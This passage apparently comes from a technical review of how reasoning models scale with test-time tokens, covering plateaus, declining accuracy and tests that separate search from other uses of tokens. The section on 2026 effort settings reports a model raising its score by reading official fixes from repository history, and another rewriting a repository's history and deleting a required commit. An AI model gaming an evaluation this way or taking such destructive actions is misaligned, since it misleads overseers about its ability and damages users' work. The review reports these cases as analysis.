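This is the crossover that idealized search predicts. Once each chain has enough tokens to finish, adding more chains improves accuracy more than lengthening them. That point comes at a smaller token budget for questions that need only a short answer than for tasks that need many actions on a computer.

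The result for Humanity's Last Exam is the most informative about plateaus. A single run had nearly stopped improving, yet fresh runs with the same total budget solved 19 points more of the questions. The long runs had therefore got stuck on questions the models could answer. Faulty grading can't explain much of this gain, because two stronger models regraded a sample and found that the original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions.

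On HealthBench the gain is less convincing. The grader's scores differed from those of the stronger models by a standard deviation of 0.24, and a response passed if it scored above 0.38. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but this holds for an average, not for the best of ten. A response whose correct score is 0.30 would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such responses would pass 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors clustered by question, so the actual chance is lower, but some of the 28-point gain probably comes from grading errors.

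### Why newer models gain more

Newer models usually reached higher scores at the cap. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of progress: solving more tasks, solving them more consistently, and solving them with fewer tokens. They counted a task as solvable by a model if the model solved it in at least two runs.

The estimated share of tasks within reach grew most. Between the oldest and newest models, it rose by 63 points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the FrontierMath gain may come from its public problems appearing in newer models' training data. Consistency on tasks within reach improved on every test except HealthBench.

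Token savings were less consistent across benchmarks. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, and two-thirds as many on TerminalBench. Token use did not differ significantly on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

In the search model, an equal token saving on every problem moves a benchmark curve to the left, while better guidance at each step makes it steeper. The capture-the-flag curves moved left and became steeper, with slopes increasing almost consistently by release date across ten models. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model had the steeper slope in about 12 of 15 pairs, but this is weak evidence because there were only six models. Slopes on the other three tests hardly changed.

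The growth in consistency resembles the effect of skipping fewer branches. If the chance of keeping a needed branch rises from 98% to 99%, success rises from 83% to 91% at depth 10, and from 37% to 61% at depth 50. Consistency also improved more on harder tasks in FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag exercises. But easy tasks leave less room for improvement whatever the cause, so this pattern would probably appear even without search.

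Newer models also gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones. They may be better at recovering from a bad start, or at working from summaries of their earlier text.

### Questions of fact

Extra reasoning helps least when the answer is a fact that the model either knows or doesn't. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions, without access to the web or other sources. They varied the effort setting or thinking budget where a model had one, and used budget forcing on the rest.

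Accuracy stayed mostly flat as models used more reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many at high effort as at low effort, but its scores almost didn't change. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points from nearly three times as much thinking. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort and nothing beyond medium effort.

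Two Gemini 2.5 models were an exception at first. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they gained over six points as their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stopped improving. At the smallest budgets they often couldn't finish their reasoning, so the early gain came from lifting a limit the test had imposed.

Longer reasoning changed how often some models answered. The prompt told most of them to admit when they weren't sure. At higher effort, the share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort.

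Zhao and colleagues explain the flat curves with a limit from information theory. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, don't follow from anything in the question. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so it can't add information about such a fact. If a model has narrowed a birthday down to ten equally likely dates, its single answer will be right 10% of the time, however long it reasons.

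But ten different guesses are certain to include the right date. When a model lacks the necessary knowledge, its accuracy can therefore stay flat as the token budget grows if it submits one answer, but rise if any correct submission counts. This may explain part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues say the runs consist largely of many short attempts.

### One test, two models

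A plateau can also come from the model rather than the test. In *Claw-Eval*, a set of tasks for AI agents, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two models at three effort settings on 161 office-style tasks, such as managing email and calendars. A task counted as solved only if the model passed it in all three trials.

| Model and effort | Output tokens per run | Tool calls per run | Tasks passed three times |
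|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low | 2,381 | 12.5 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 3,631 | 15.1 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 5,518 | 18.1 | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 1,659 | 5.9 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2,014 | 6.2 | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 4,342 | 11.6 | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4's scores stayed within four points, and the drop from medium to high was only two tasks. Gemini gained 23.6 points, nearly all of them in the last step. Requiring three passes probably magnifies that gain. If all the tasks were equally hard, the gain would correspond to a rise from 69% to 82% in the chance of passing a single trial.

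The number of tool calls may explain why the curves differ. At high effort, Gemini made about as many calls as GPT-5.4 did at low effort, and scored almost as well. At lower settings, Gemini may have stopped before doing all the work. Among tasks that models in the study failed three times, Ye and colleagues attribute 22% of failures to acting without reading the supplied data and 14% to stopping before completing the required steps. If tasks require a minimum amount of work, scores would rise steeply and then plateau whether or not the model was searching.

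GPT-5.4 still had room to improve on the test, because Claude Opus 4.8 passed 75.2% of the same tasks three times. GPT-5.4 could also solve some of the tasks it failed, since it passed 75.8% of the tasks at least once.

### Telling the causes apart

The earlier sections give several reasons for a curve to flatten, and each suggests a different way to make it rise again.

| Cause of the plateau | What should raise it | Closest match |
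|---|---|---|
| Test exhausted | Harder problems | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench |
| Precision ceiling | A more reliable check on answers | Humanity's Last Exam without feedback |
| Skipped branches | Fresh attempts | Long runs on Humanity's Last Exam |
| Missing knowledge | Access to the facts | SimpleQA |
| Limits of the test protocol | Different caps, stopping rules or scoring | Gemini 2.5 with 256 thinking tokens |

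Exhaustion is the easiest to recognise because the score is near 100%. A lower plateau might also mean that the remaining problems have faulty answer keys, but this is less likely if another model scores higher.

Humanity's Last Exam appears twice because feedback and fresh runs both helped. A model that wrongly accepts its own answer behaves like the solver with an imperfect check, while one that never considers the right approach behaves like the solver that skips a branch. Either model can give the same wrong answer three times in a row, and the stopping rule doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then rejected it.

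The SWE-Bench Pro plateau is harder to explain. Fresh runs added about three points, and feedback also added about three, so neither stuck runs nor poor self-checking explains most of the 30% of tasks that remained unsolved. The models may have lacked some skill or knowledge, or they may have needed far more attempts. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these possibilities well, since a task with a 5% success rate per run would still go unsolved 60% of the time.

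For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack medical knowledge, that the grader may not recognise better answers, or that their software may be poorly suited to the test. Their data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The reason the Fable 5.1 curve flattens is also unclear, because the index combines tests whose scores may have stopped rising for different reasons.

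## Why can longer reasoning lower accuracy?

A search with a reliable check cannot get worse as its budget grows, because it replaces its current answer only when the check confirms a better one. If accuracy falls when a model reasons for longer, at least one assumption of idealized search must be false. Submitting the top-scoring answer from a large pool can lower accuracy when the scorer overrates some wrong answers. Accuracy can also fall within one chain of thought, because a model may find the right answer and later replace it. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests when only the first or last submission counted.

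### Reviews that correct and reviews that spoil

Suppose a model writes an answer and then reviews it again and again. Each review corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability e. If the current answer is right with probability A, then after one more review that probability is

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)r.

If each review corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a correct one with probability e, accuracy approaches r/(r + e), the level at which reviews spoil as many answers as they correct. Each review multiplies the remaining distance from this limit by 1 − r − e.

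With r = 0.10 and e = 0.01, the limit is 91%. Accuracy moves towards this limit, rising on a problem that starts at 20% and falling on one that starts at 95%. To stay at 99% accuracy, the model's rate of correcting wrong answers (r) would have to be 99 times its rate of spoiling right ones (e). Reviews are therefore most likely to lower accuracy on problems the model already gets right almost every time.

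On a single problem with fixed rates, accuracy moves in only one direction as long as r + e is below 1. Accuracy can rise and then fall only if the test mixes different problems or the rates change as the text grows. For example, suppose a test set has two equal halves. On the harder half, the model starts at 20%, with r = 0.10 and e = 0.01. On the easier half, it starts at 90%, with r = 0.01 and e = 0.03. Easy questions with one tempting wrong answer might behave like this, since a model that has chosen the wrong answer would rarely switch away from it.

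| Reviews | Harder half | Easier half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 51% | 78% | 64.7% |
| 10 | 69% | 68% | 68.5% |
| 15 | 79% | 60% | 69.4% |
| 40 | 90% | 38% | 64.0% |
| No limit | 91% | 25% | 58.0% |

Average accuracy peaks at 15 reviews. Most answers on the harder half of the questions start out wrong, so reviews correct them quickly at first, but then the corrections run out. On the easier half, reviews turn right answers into wrong ones more slowly but for longer. At 1,000 tokens per review, the peak comes at 15,000 tokens, and an experiment that stopped there would show only the rise in accuracy.

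The verifier described earlier also gives values for r and e. Suppose the model checks its current answer and, if it rejects it, writes a new attempt that is right with probability p. Then r = (1 − f)p and e = (1 − τ)(1 − p). In the earlier example with p = 0.05, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, accuracy levelled off at 49%. Now suppose the software makes the model keep checking after it first accepts an answer, and submits the last answer. If each check is independent of the last, accuracy falls to 40% after five more checks and eventually to 33%. The model still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but a rejection can replace a previously accepted answer with a new attempt, which is usually wrong.

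### Published versions of the model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula. They estimated both rates by asking each question again once, then predicted accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured curves for eight models, all now old, on eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. With a perfect verifier, which makes e zero, accuracy rose towards 100%.

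Five reviews are too few to reveal a later decline in accuracy. In the example with two halves, someone who pooled all the questions would at first measure r as 9.0% and e as 2.6%, and would predict that accuracy would rise steadily to 77%. After five reviews, the forecast would be 65.3% and the actual accuracy 64.7%. After 40, the forecast would be 13 points too high. The pooled rates change because the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones the model seldom corrects. By the fortieth review, the pooled r has dropped to about 2%.

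Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the model to reasoning models in *MarkovScale*. They call it a two-state Markov process because the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is. More rounds raise accuracy on a question if it starts below r/(r + e) and lower it if it starts above. Their system estimates the starting accuracy and skips the reviews when it is already high enough.

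For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the predicted and measured limits differed by an average of 2.88 points on five mathematics tests. Some of that agreement may have been unavoidable. In a long run, an answer has to switch from right to wrong about as often as it switches back, so r/(r + e), calculated from that run's switches, nearly equals the run's average accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they counted the switches in the same runs they used to measure accuracy.

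Their results for plain repeated reviewing also fit the idea that models with high initial accuracy have little room to improve. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 71% to about 91% on GSM8K, while QwQ-32B started at 94.8% and stayed within a point of that. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, QwQ scored 85.0% without reviews, 87.5% with a limit of eight rounds, 75.0% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the drop from 87.5% to 75.0% is a difference of five problems.

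### Making a chain continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used budget forcing on three small DeepSeek models, adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three mathematics tests. When the smallest model instead used 16,000 tokens for independent chains, with the answer chosen by vote, its accuracy on GSM8K was about ten points higher than with its normal reasoning.

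Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. They imagine answers as points on a line, with a bell curve of reward around the best one. Let D be the distance from the model's average answer to the best answer, and let V be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The expected reward is then proportional to

exp(−D²/2V)/√V,

which is highest when V = D². If the average answer is far off, some extra spread brings more answers near the target, and too much spread scatters them past it. If the average answer is already on target, any extra spread does harm. They conclude that the early gains are an illusion, produced by randomness and not by better reasoning.

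That conclusion doesn't follow for mathematics problems, because their answers don't lie on a line where a wider spread eventually covers the right one. A random guess on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so a model that gets five more questions right out of every hundred has probably worked some of them out.

Their main evidence is a measurement of entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy rose 1.5 points, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. If entropy describes distinct answers and is calculated with natural logarithms, these last two figures would require about 90,000 equally likely wrong answers per question, so the measure probably counts different wordings of one answer as different. Rising entropy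 also fits the revision model, in which reviews change a right answer to a wrong one in some runs but not in others.

Forcing a model to continue may also lower accuracy by filling the chain with old attempts. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, tested this by letting the model attend only to the question, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest of the later revisions. They chose the shortest because long revisions are more often attempts to recover from a mistake. Averaged over five reasoning tasks, the accuracy of two DeepSeek models stayed higher and steadier than with ordinary forcing, even after many added rounds.

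The models went through just as many rounds of review, so the number of rounds alone can't explain the usual decline. When a model works from a similar amount of text in each round, r and e should stay roughly constant, and accuracy should settle at a limit. In an ordinary chain, accumulating clutter may lower r or raise e. The result again counts against the idea that a model benefits from seeing its failed branches. It also favours limited attention, which Guo and colleagues blame for declines in long chains, over the explanation they cite from Wu and colleagues, that errors accumulate at every step. Metel and colleagues didn't fully separate the two explanations, because keeping the shortest revision may also have removed the worst mistakes.

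Accuracy can fall even in chains that a model ends naturally, though these may behave better than forced chains, which often end in repetitive loops. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted natural chains from six models at intervals and sampled 16 answers at each point. Depending on the model, accuracy at the end of the chain was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its highest measured value. Changes early in the chain were more often improvements, while later steps mostly changed nothing and did harm more often than earlier ones.

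The size of that gap is uncertain because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right at every point in a chain. With 16 answers sampled at each of 20 points, the highest measured accuracy would average about 96%, so accuracy would seem to fall by 16 percentage points even though it never changed. Averaging over many chains before looking for the peak would remove most of this error.

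### Harder problems draw longer reasoning

Much of the evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy comes from comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are usually longer, but difficulty can cause both the length and the error. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5's average trace grew from 4,154 tokens at the easiest level to 19,862 at the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Pooling the puzzles across levels would give a strong negative correlation between length and accuracy, even if extra tokens helped on every puzzle.

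Comparing several reasoning traces for the same question controls for question difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this and found that length hardly mattered on questions the model almost always or almost never solved. On the rest, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and lower for much shorter or longer traces. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) also compared traces for the same question and found that shorter ones with less reviewing were generally more accurate. The share of a trace's steps that belonged to failed attempts predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

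Even these comparisons don't show that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. If the depth-first search from the running example is stopped after half the tree, half the runs find the goal, after an average of 123,000 tokens, and the other half fail after using all 246,000. The problem is the same every time, and every failure is longer than every success, yet more tokens could only have helped. A trace may be long because the search started down the wrong branch.

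In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared longer and shorter traces that followed the same plan. They sampled many answers to each question from 25 models, paired traces where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and used a separate model to check that the plans matched. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before the pairing and about zero afterwards. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were only half a point less accurate on MATH-500.

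So wordiness does almost no harm. But a longer search differs from a shorter one mainly in trying more plans, and the pairing excludes any effect of that, good or bad. Wang and Reid did find that the content of the extra tokens mattered. In a family of DeepSeek models where the longer trace was 1.9 points more accurate, the extra text was more likely to contain checks when the longer trace did better. Extra elaboration made no difference in any family.

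| Comparison | What can still mislead |
|---|---|
| Short and long traces for different questions | Harder questions produce longer traces |
| Several traces for one question | Attempts that go wrong early run longer |
| Traces for one question with the same plan | It leaves out the effects of changing plans |
| One trace, interrupted at several points | The best point looks better than it was |
| One trace, forced to continue | The model might never write such text by itself |
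| The same questions at assigned lengths or effort settings | The setting may change more than the length |

Assigning the reasoning length avoids the confound because a question's difficulty or a bad start can't affect which length an attempt is assigned. Interrupting or extending a single trace also avoids it because the question and the opening stay the same.

### Tasks designed to produce a decline

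In the best-known study of these accuracy declines, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In the controlled setup, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning and averaged the results for each requested amount. In the natural setup, they sampled five answers to each question without assigning a length, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

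"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so it used tasks designed to produce one. Some were simple counting questions with distractions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another task asked for a student's grade based on details such as hours of study and sleep. The last used logic-grid puzzles, most of them with distracting clues.

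| Task | Controlled lengths | Natural lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with distracting mathematics | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions; o3 fell slightly |
| Counting, with distracting code | Opus 4 fell to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 was flat | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 was flat |
| Predicting grades, no examples given | Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse |
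| Logic-grid puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was noisy; R1 fell | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all fell |

A commenter on the LessWrong page *inverse scaling in test time compute 2* objected that confusion might make a model both reason for longer and answer wrongly, even on the same question. This is a serious problem for the natural setup. R1's drop from 70% to 30% appeared only in that setup, and accuracy on logic grids declined more strongly and consistently there. Gema and colleagues found that the shortest traces on those puzzles were systematic and the longest were full of second-guessing, as we would expect if the objection is right.

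The objection doesn't explain the controlled results, because they are averaged by requested length, which mixes attempts where the model was confused with attempts where it wasn't. Opus 4's decline on the counting questions is therefore real. It also fits the revision model, because accuracy that starts near 100% has hardly any room to rise. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and gave a wrong one. In a variant that resembled famous paradoxes, some models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it instead of answering the trivial question.

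On the grades task, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to give less weight to hours of study, which correlated at 0.73 with the real grades, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The model could check its guesses against the examples, so extra reasoning no longer led it away from a good first guess.

A longer search can also lower accuracy when a question has no answer and the solver should report that it can't be settled. The solver gets this right only if its check rejects every candidate. If the check independently accepts each wrong candidate with probability f, the chance of rejecting all N is (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.05, that is 60% after ten candidates and 21% after 30. On these questions, a larger budget makes even an otherwise ideal search less accurate whenever f is above zero.

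*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested models with five assigned amounts of reasoning. On questions with no determinable answer, models recognised this 77.1% of the time when they replied directly and 62.1% of the time with the most reasoning. Accuracy on control questions, which had answers, stayed near 82%. About 11 points of the 15-point drop in recognition occurred between direct replies and the shortest reasoning condition, so most of the harm came from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning for longer.

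### Effort settings on 2026 models

The models in the "Wait" experiments and in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* are now old. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. It ran each model at several effort settings on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and software issues from SWE-Bench Pro.

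Higher effort usually raised the overall score. On the mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each, the top setting scored highest or tied for highest for seven of the eight models. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, lost two points. But every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. Between high effort and the next setting, xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks it had previously solved and solved five it had previously failed, so its total fell from 76 of the 89 tasks to 73.

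Each model had only one run per task at each setting, so luck could easily produce this pattern. If 13 tasks change and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there is a 58% chance that the split will be at least as uneven as eight to five. Sun and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run at the lower setting succeeded and all four at the higher setting failed. All five models with data still lost tasks at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh.

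Four runs don't rule out luck either. A task with a 30% success rate at both settings has an 18% chance of counting as lost. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the reversals occur about as often as chance would produce, so they don't treat them as evidence that higher effort made any task harder.

Their data on retries are consistent with this. If low effort had a real advantage on many tasks, a low-effort attempt followed by a top-effort retry should solve more tasks than two top-effort attempts. In DeepSWE, it solved fewer for all five models (76.8% compared with 79.9% for GPT-5.6-sol). Starting at low effort did cost less, with an average of $3.80 per task instead of $6.04 for GPT-5.6-sol.

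At higher effort, the models also checked their work more, both on tasks they passed at the lowest and highest settings and on tasks they failed at both. On one command-line task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a repository's history and removed a commit that the evaluator required, while its run at a lower setting passed. Unlike an idealized search, which can always return to an earlier node, an agent can't always undo its changes to a computer, so extra steps can do harm even if the model later notices the mistake.

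Most of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent gain from higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the answer. The original environment includes each project's history, which can contain the official fix. The model read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. The comparison used only 44 tasks, so it could miss a modest real gain.

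Visual tasks give the clearest sign of a decline in a recent model. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models on the same 200 questions about physical mechanisms, at low and high effort. OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16. If the questions were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the questions came in groups of ten, each about one apparatus. The paper suggests that with more effort a model may notice more details of an image without interpreting them any better, and then rely on its misreadings in later steps.

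On another visual test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), extra effort didn't clearly lower accuracy, but it helped little. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, a gain of seven questions out of 85, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The models failed to get the right evidence from the image, and reasoning for longer about the wrong evidence couldn't make up for that.

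## Which measurements could tell search from other uses of tokens?

Accuracy that rises with the token budget is weak evidence that a model is searching, because a benchmark whose problems are evenly spread in difficulty can produce the same curve however the model uses its tokens. A better test changes one feature of a problem at a time, such as its depth or the number of options at each step, and measures how many tokens the model uses.

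Search has three main rivals as an explanation:

- Running a fixed procedure. Adding a list of numbers takes more steps when the list is longer, but the next step is never in doubt.
- Averaging out slips. The model works through the same steps several times and keeps the answer that comes up most often.
- Recalling more. The model writes out facts and methods from its training until one of them fits the problem.

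### What each account predicts

In the running example, with three options per step and one goal at depth 8, a depth-first search uses 246,000 tokens on average. A procedure that always gives the right next step uses 400 tokens. A solver that repeats its work to average out slips uses 400 tokens per repeat. Recall has no comparable formula, because the number of tokens it uses depends on how soon the right method comes up.

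The table shows how the average number of tokens would change with the problem, assuming a 2% chance of a slip at each step where slips matter.

| Change to the problem | Systematic search | Fixed procedure | Averaging out slips | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 9 instead of 8 | 3 times as many | 1.1 times | 1.15 times | No set change |
| Four options per step instead of three | 9 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
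| First step given as a hint | A third | Seven-eighths | About seven-eighths | Large drop only if the hint suggests the method |
| Four solutions instead of one | Two-fifths | Unchanged, or no answer | More, if repeats reach different solutions | Unchanged |
| No solution | Twice as many, and the same on every run | Unchanged, if the procedure can detect this | Unchanged, if the procedure can detect this | Depends on when the model stops |

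The search figures for depth and options come from the size of the tree, which has 29,524 nodes at depth 9 with three options per step and 87,381 at depth 8 with four. If m solutions lie at random among L leaves, the search reaches the first of them after (L + 1)/(m + 1) leaves on average. With 6,561 leaves, that is 3,281 for one solution and 1,312 for four. A procedure that draws only forced conclusions can't finish a problem with several solutions, because the clues don't force any one of them.

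Problems with no solution give the most distinctive prediction. With no goal to find, a systematic search visits all 9,841 nodes every time. When there is one goal, the search may stop anywhere between its first leaf and its last, so its length varies widely from run to run. A solver that makes random attempts would never finish a problem with no solution, so these problems can also distinguish systematic search from guessing.

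Varying depth alone is less useful, because slips also compound with depth. At depth 200, with a 2% chance of a slip at each step, only 1.8% of passes succeed, and a solver with a reliable check needs 57 passes on average. Its token use grows exponentially with depth, as in a search with an effective branching factor of 1.02. Adding options is a better test, since extra branches add no tokens for a solver that already picks the right one without searching.

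But the extra options have to look plausible. If the model can rule out most wrong steps immediately, wrong branches end early and the work grows only in proportion to depth, as it does for a fixed procedure. A useful experiment would add branches whose faults appear several steps later.

### Growth with problem size

Most studies vary problem size, which may change a problem's depth, its options and the amount of text to read at the same time. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Inputs had from 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each size.

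The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem size, towards a floor that on some tasks reflected guessing. On addition, the fitted decline corresponds to a 3.7% chance of a slip at each number for the smallest model and about 0.3% for the largest. We would expect this pattern from a fixed procedure with occasional errors, but a search that sometimes skips a needed branch also loses accuracy exponentially with depth, so the accuracy curve can't distinguish the two.

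Output length is more informative. Among correct answers, it grew as a power of the input size. For finding an item by its position, the exponent was 0.52 to 0.57, so doubling the list made the output less than one and a half times as long. Going from 10 items to 500 would make it about nine times as long. A search whose depth grew with the list would need about 16,000 times as many tokens over that range, even with an effective branching factor of only 1.02. Larger models got more answers right but didn't consistently use fewer tokens to reach them.

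These results rule out an exponential search on those four tasks, but they aren't evidence against search on other tasks. Each of the four has a procedure whose number of steps grows no faster than the input, and a model that knows the procedure doesn't need to search. Nobody knows a procedure that solves every logic-grid puzzle efficiently as the grid grows, so a model that doesn't search on the four tasks may still search on these puzzles.

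Even on a task that requires search, exponential growth can be hard to recognise over a narrow range of sizes. If output grows by 20% with each extra unit of size, it grows about 2.5-fold from size 5 to size 10. A power law with an exponent of 1.3 gives about the same increase, and the two curves differ by at most about 8% in between.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, proposed that an ideal reasoning model would use tokens in proportion to a problem's complexity, and that its accuracy would fall exponentially with complexity. They define complexity as the number of elementary steps in the shortest valid solution, which leaves out the work of finding that solution. The number puzzle from the beginning has a three-step solution whether the solver sees it at once or first explores the rest of the tree. The proposed law for tokens therefore describes a solver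 that already knows which steps to take.

Zhang and colleagues tested two consequences of these laws on ten models. To see whether token use rises with complexity, they wrote 40 questions with 30 versions each, in which the model had to apply the same rule up to 30 times. Most models used more tokens on the longer versions. But repeating a known rule adds steps without adding choices, so this result provides little evidence about search.

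The other test joined two unrelated mathematics questions and compared the tokens used on the pair with the total for the separate questions. Most models failed this test of additivity. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it. The failures count against a simple version of either account, because the tokens used in two separate searches should also add up if the solver can check each answer on its own.

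*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) came closer to varying the number of options. It gave models a table of trials and asked them to find which two variables, out of 3 to 16, determined the outcome. The number of possible pairs grew 40-fold, from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16, but output length grew roughly linearly with the number of variables and the number of trials.

The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables, but with more variables they tended to go through the trials and eliminate every pair that a trial contradicted. When the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, however, a single trial ruled out fewer pairs, and the Qwen models kept testing pairs even when there were many. A second model classified these methods from the text, and its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 examples.

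This looks like search with increasingly good pruning, though it could also be a choice between two learned procedures. Testing every pair of variables against every trial solves the task in at most T × N(N − 1)/2 checks for N variables and T trials. This is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its steps grow only as a power of the problem's size, although Hu and colleagues say no such algorithm is known for the task. Linear output growth is therefore no evidence of a shortcut through an exponentially large tree.

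Newer models also differ in how their output length changes with the depth of a logical deduction. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, and their output grew only modestly with depth. Qwen3.5 wrote more at each greater depth, while Kimi-K2.6's output peaked around depth 16 and then fell.

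An unguided search with two options per step would need 256 times as many tokens at depth 16 as at depth 8. The flatter curves suggest either a strongly guided search or a procedure such as applying every rule until nothing new follows. The falling curve is harder to explain either way, unless the model stops early on the deepest problems.

### Comparing tokens with a solver's dead ends

Two puzzles of the same size can require very different amounts of backtracking. Researchers can estimate the difference by running a conventional solver on each puzzle and counting conflicts, the points where the solver's current assignment breaks the rules and it has to backtrack.

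*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, what they drink and so on, using a solver called Z3 to count conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, generated about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Above 30 conflicts, its output stopped growing. At 50 tokens per node, 400 tokens would cover eight nodes per conflict, which is plausible for a search that makes several deductions before it reaches a contradiction.

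But puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have larger grids, which take longer to read and fill in by any method. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept puzzle size fixed in *SMTrap* and found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still wrote more on average when Z3 hit more conflicts. The correlations across groups of puzzles were 0.90 for Sudoku and 0.79 for logic grids. Averaging within groups hides much of the variation between puzzles, so the correlation across individual puzzles is probably weaker.

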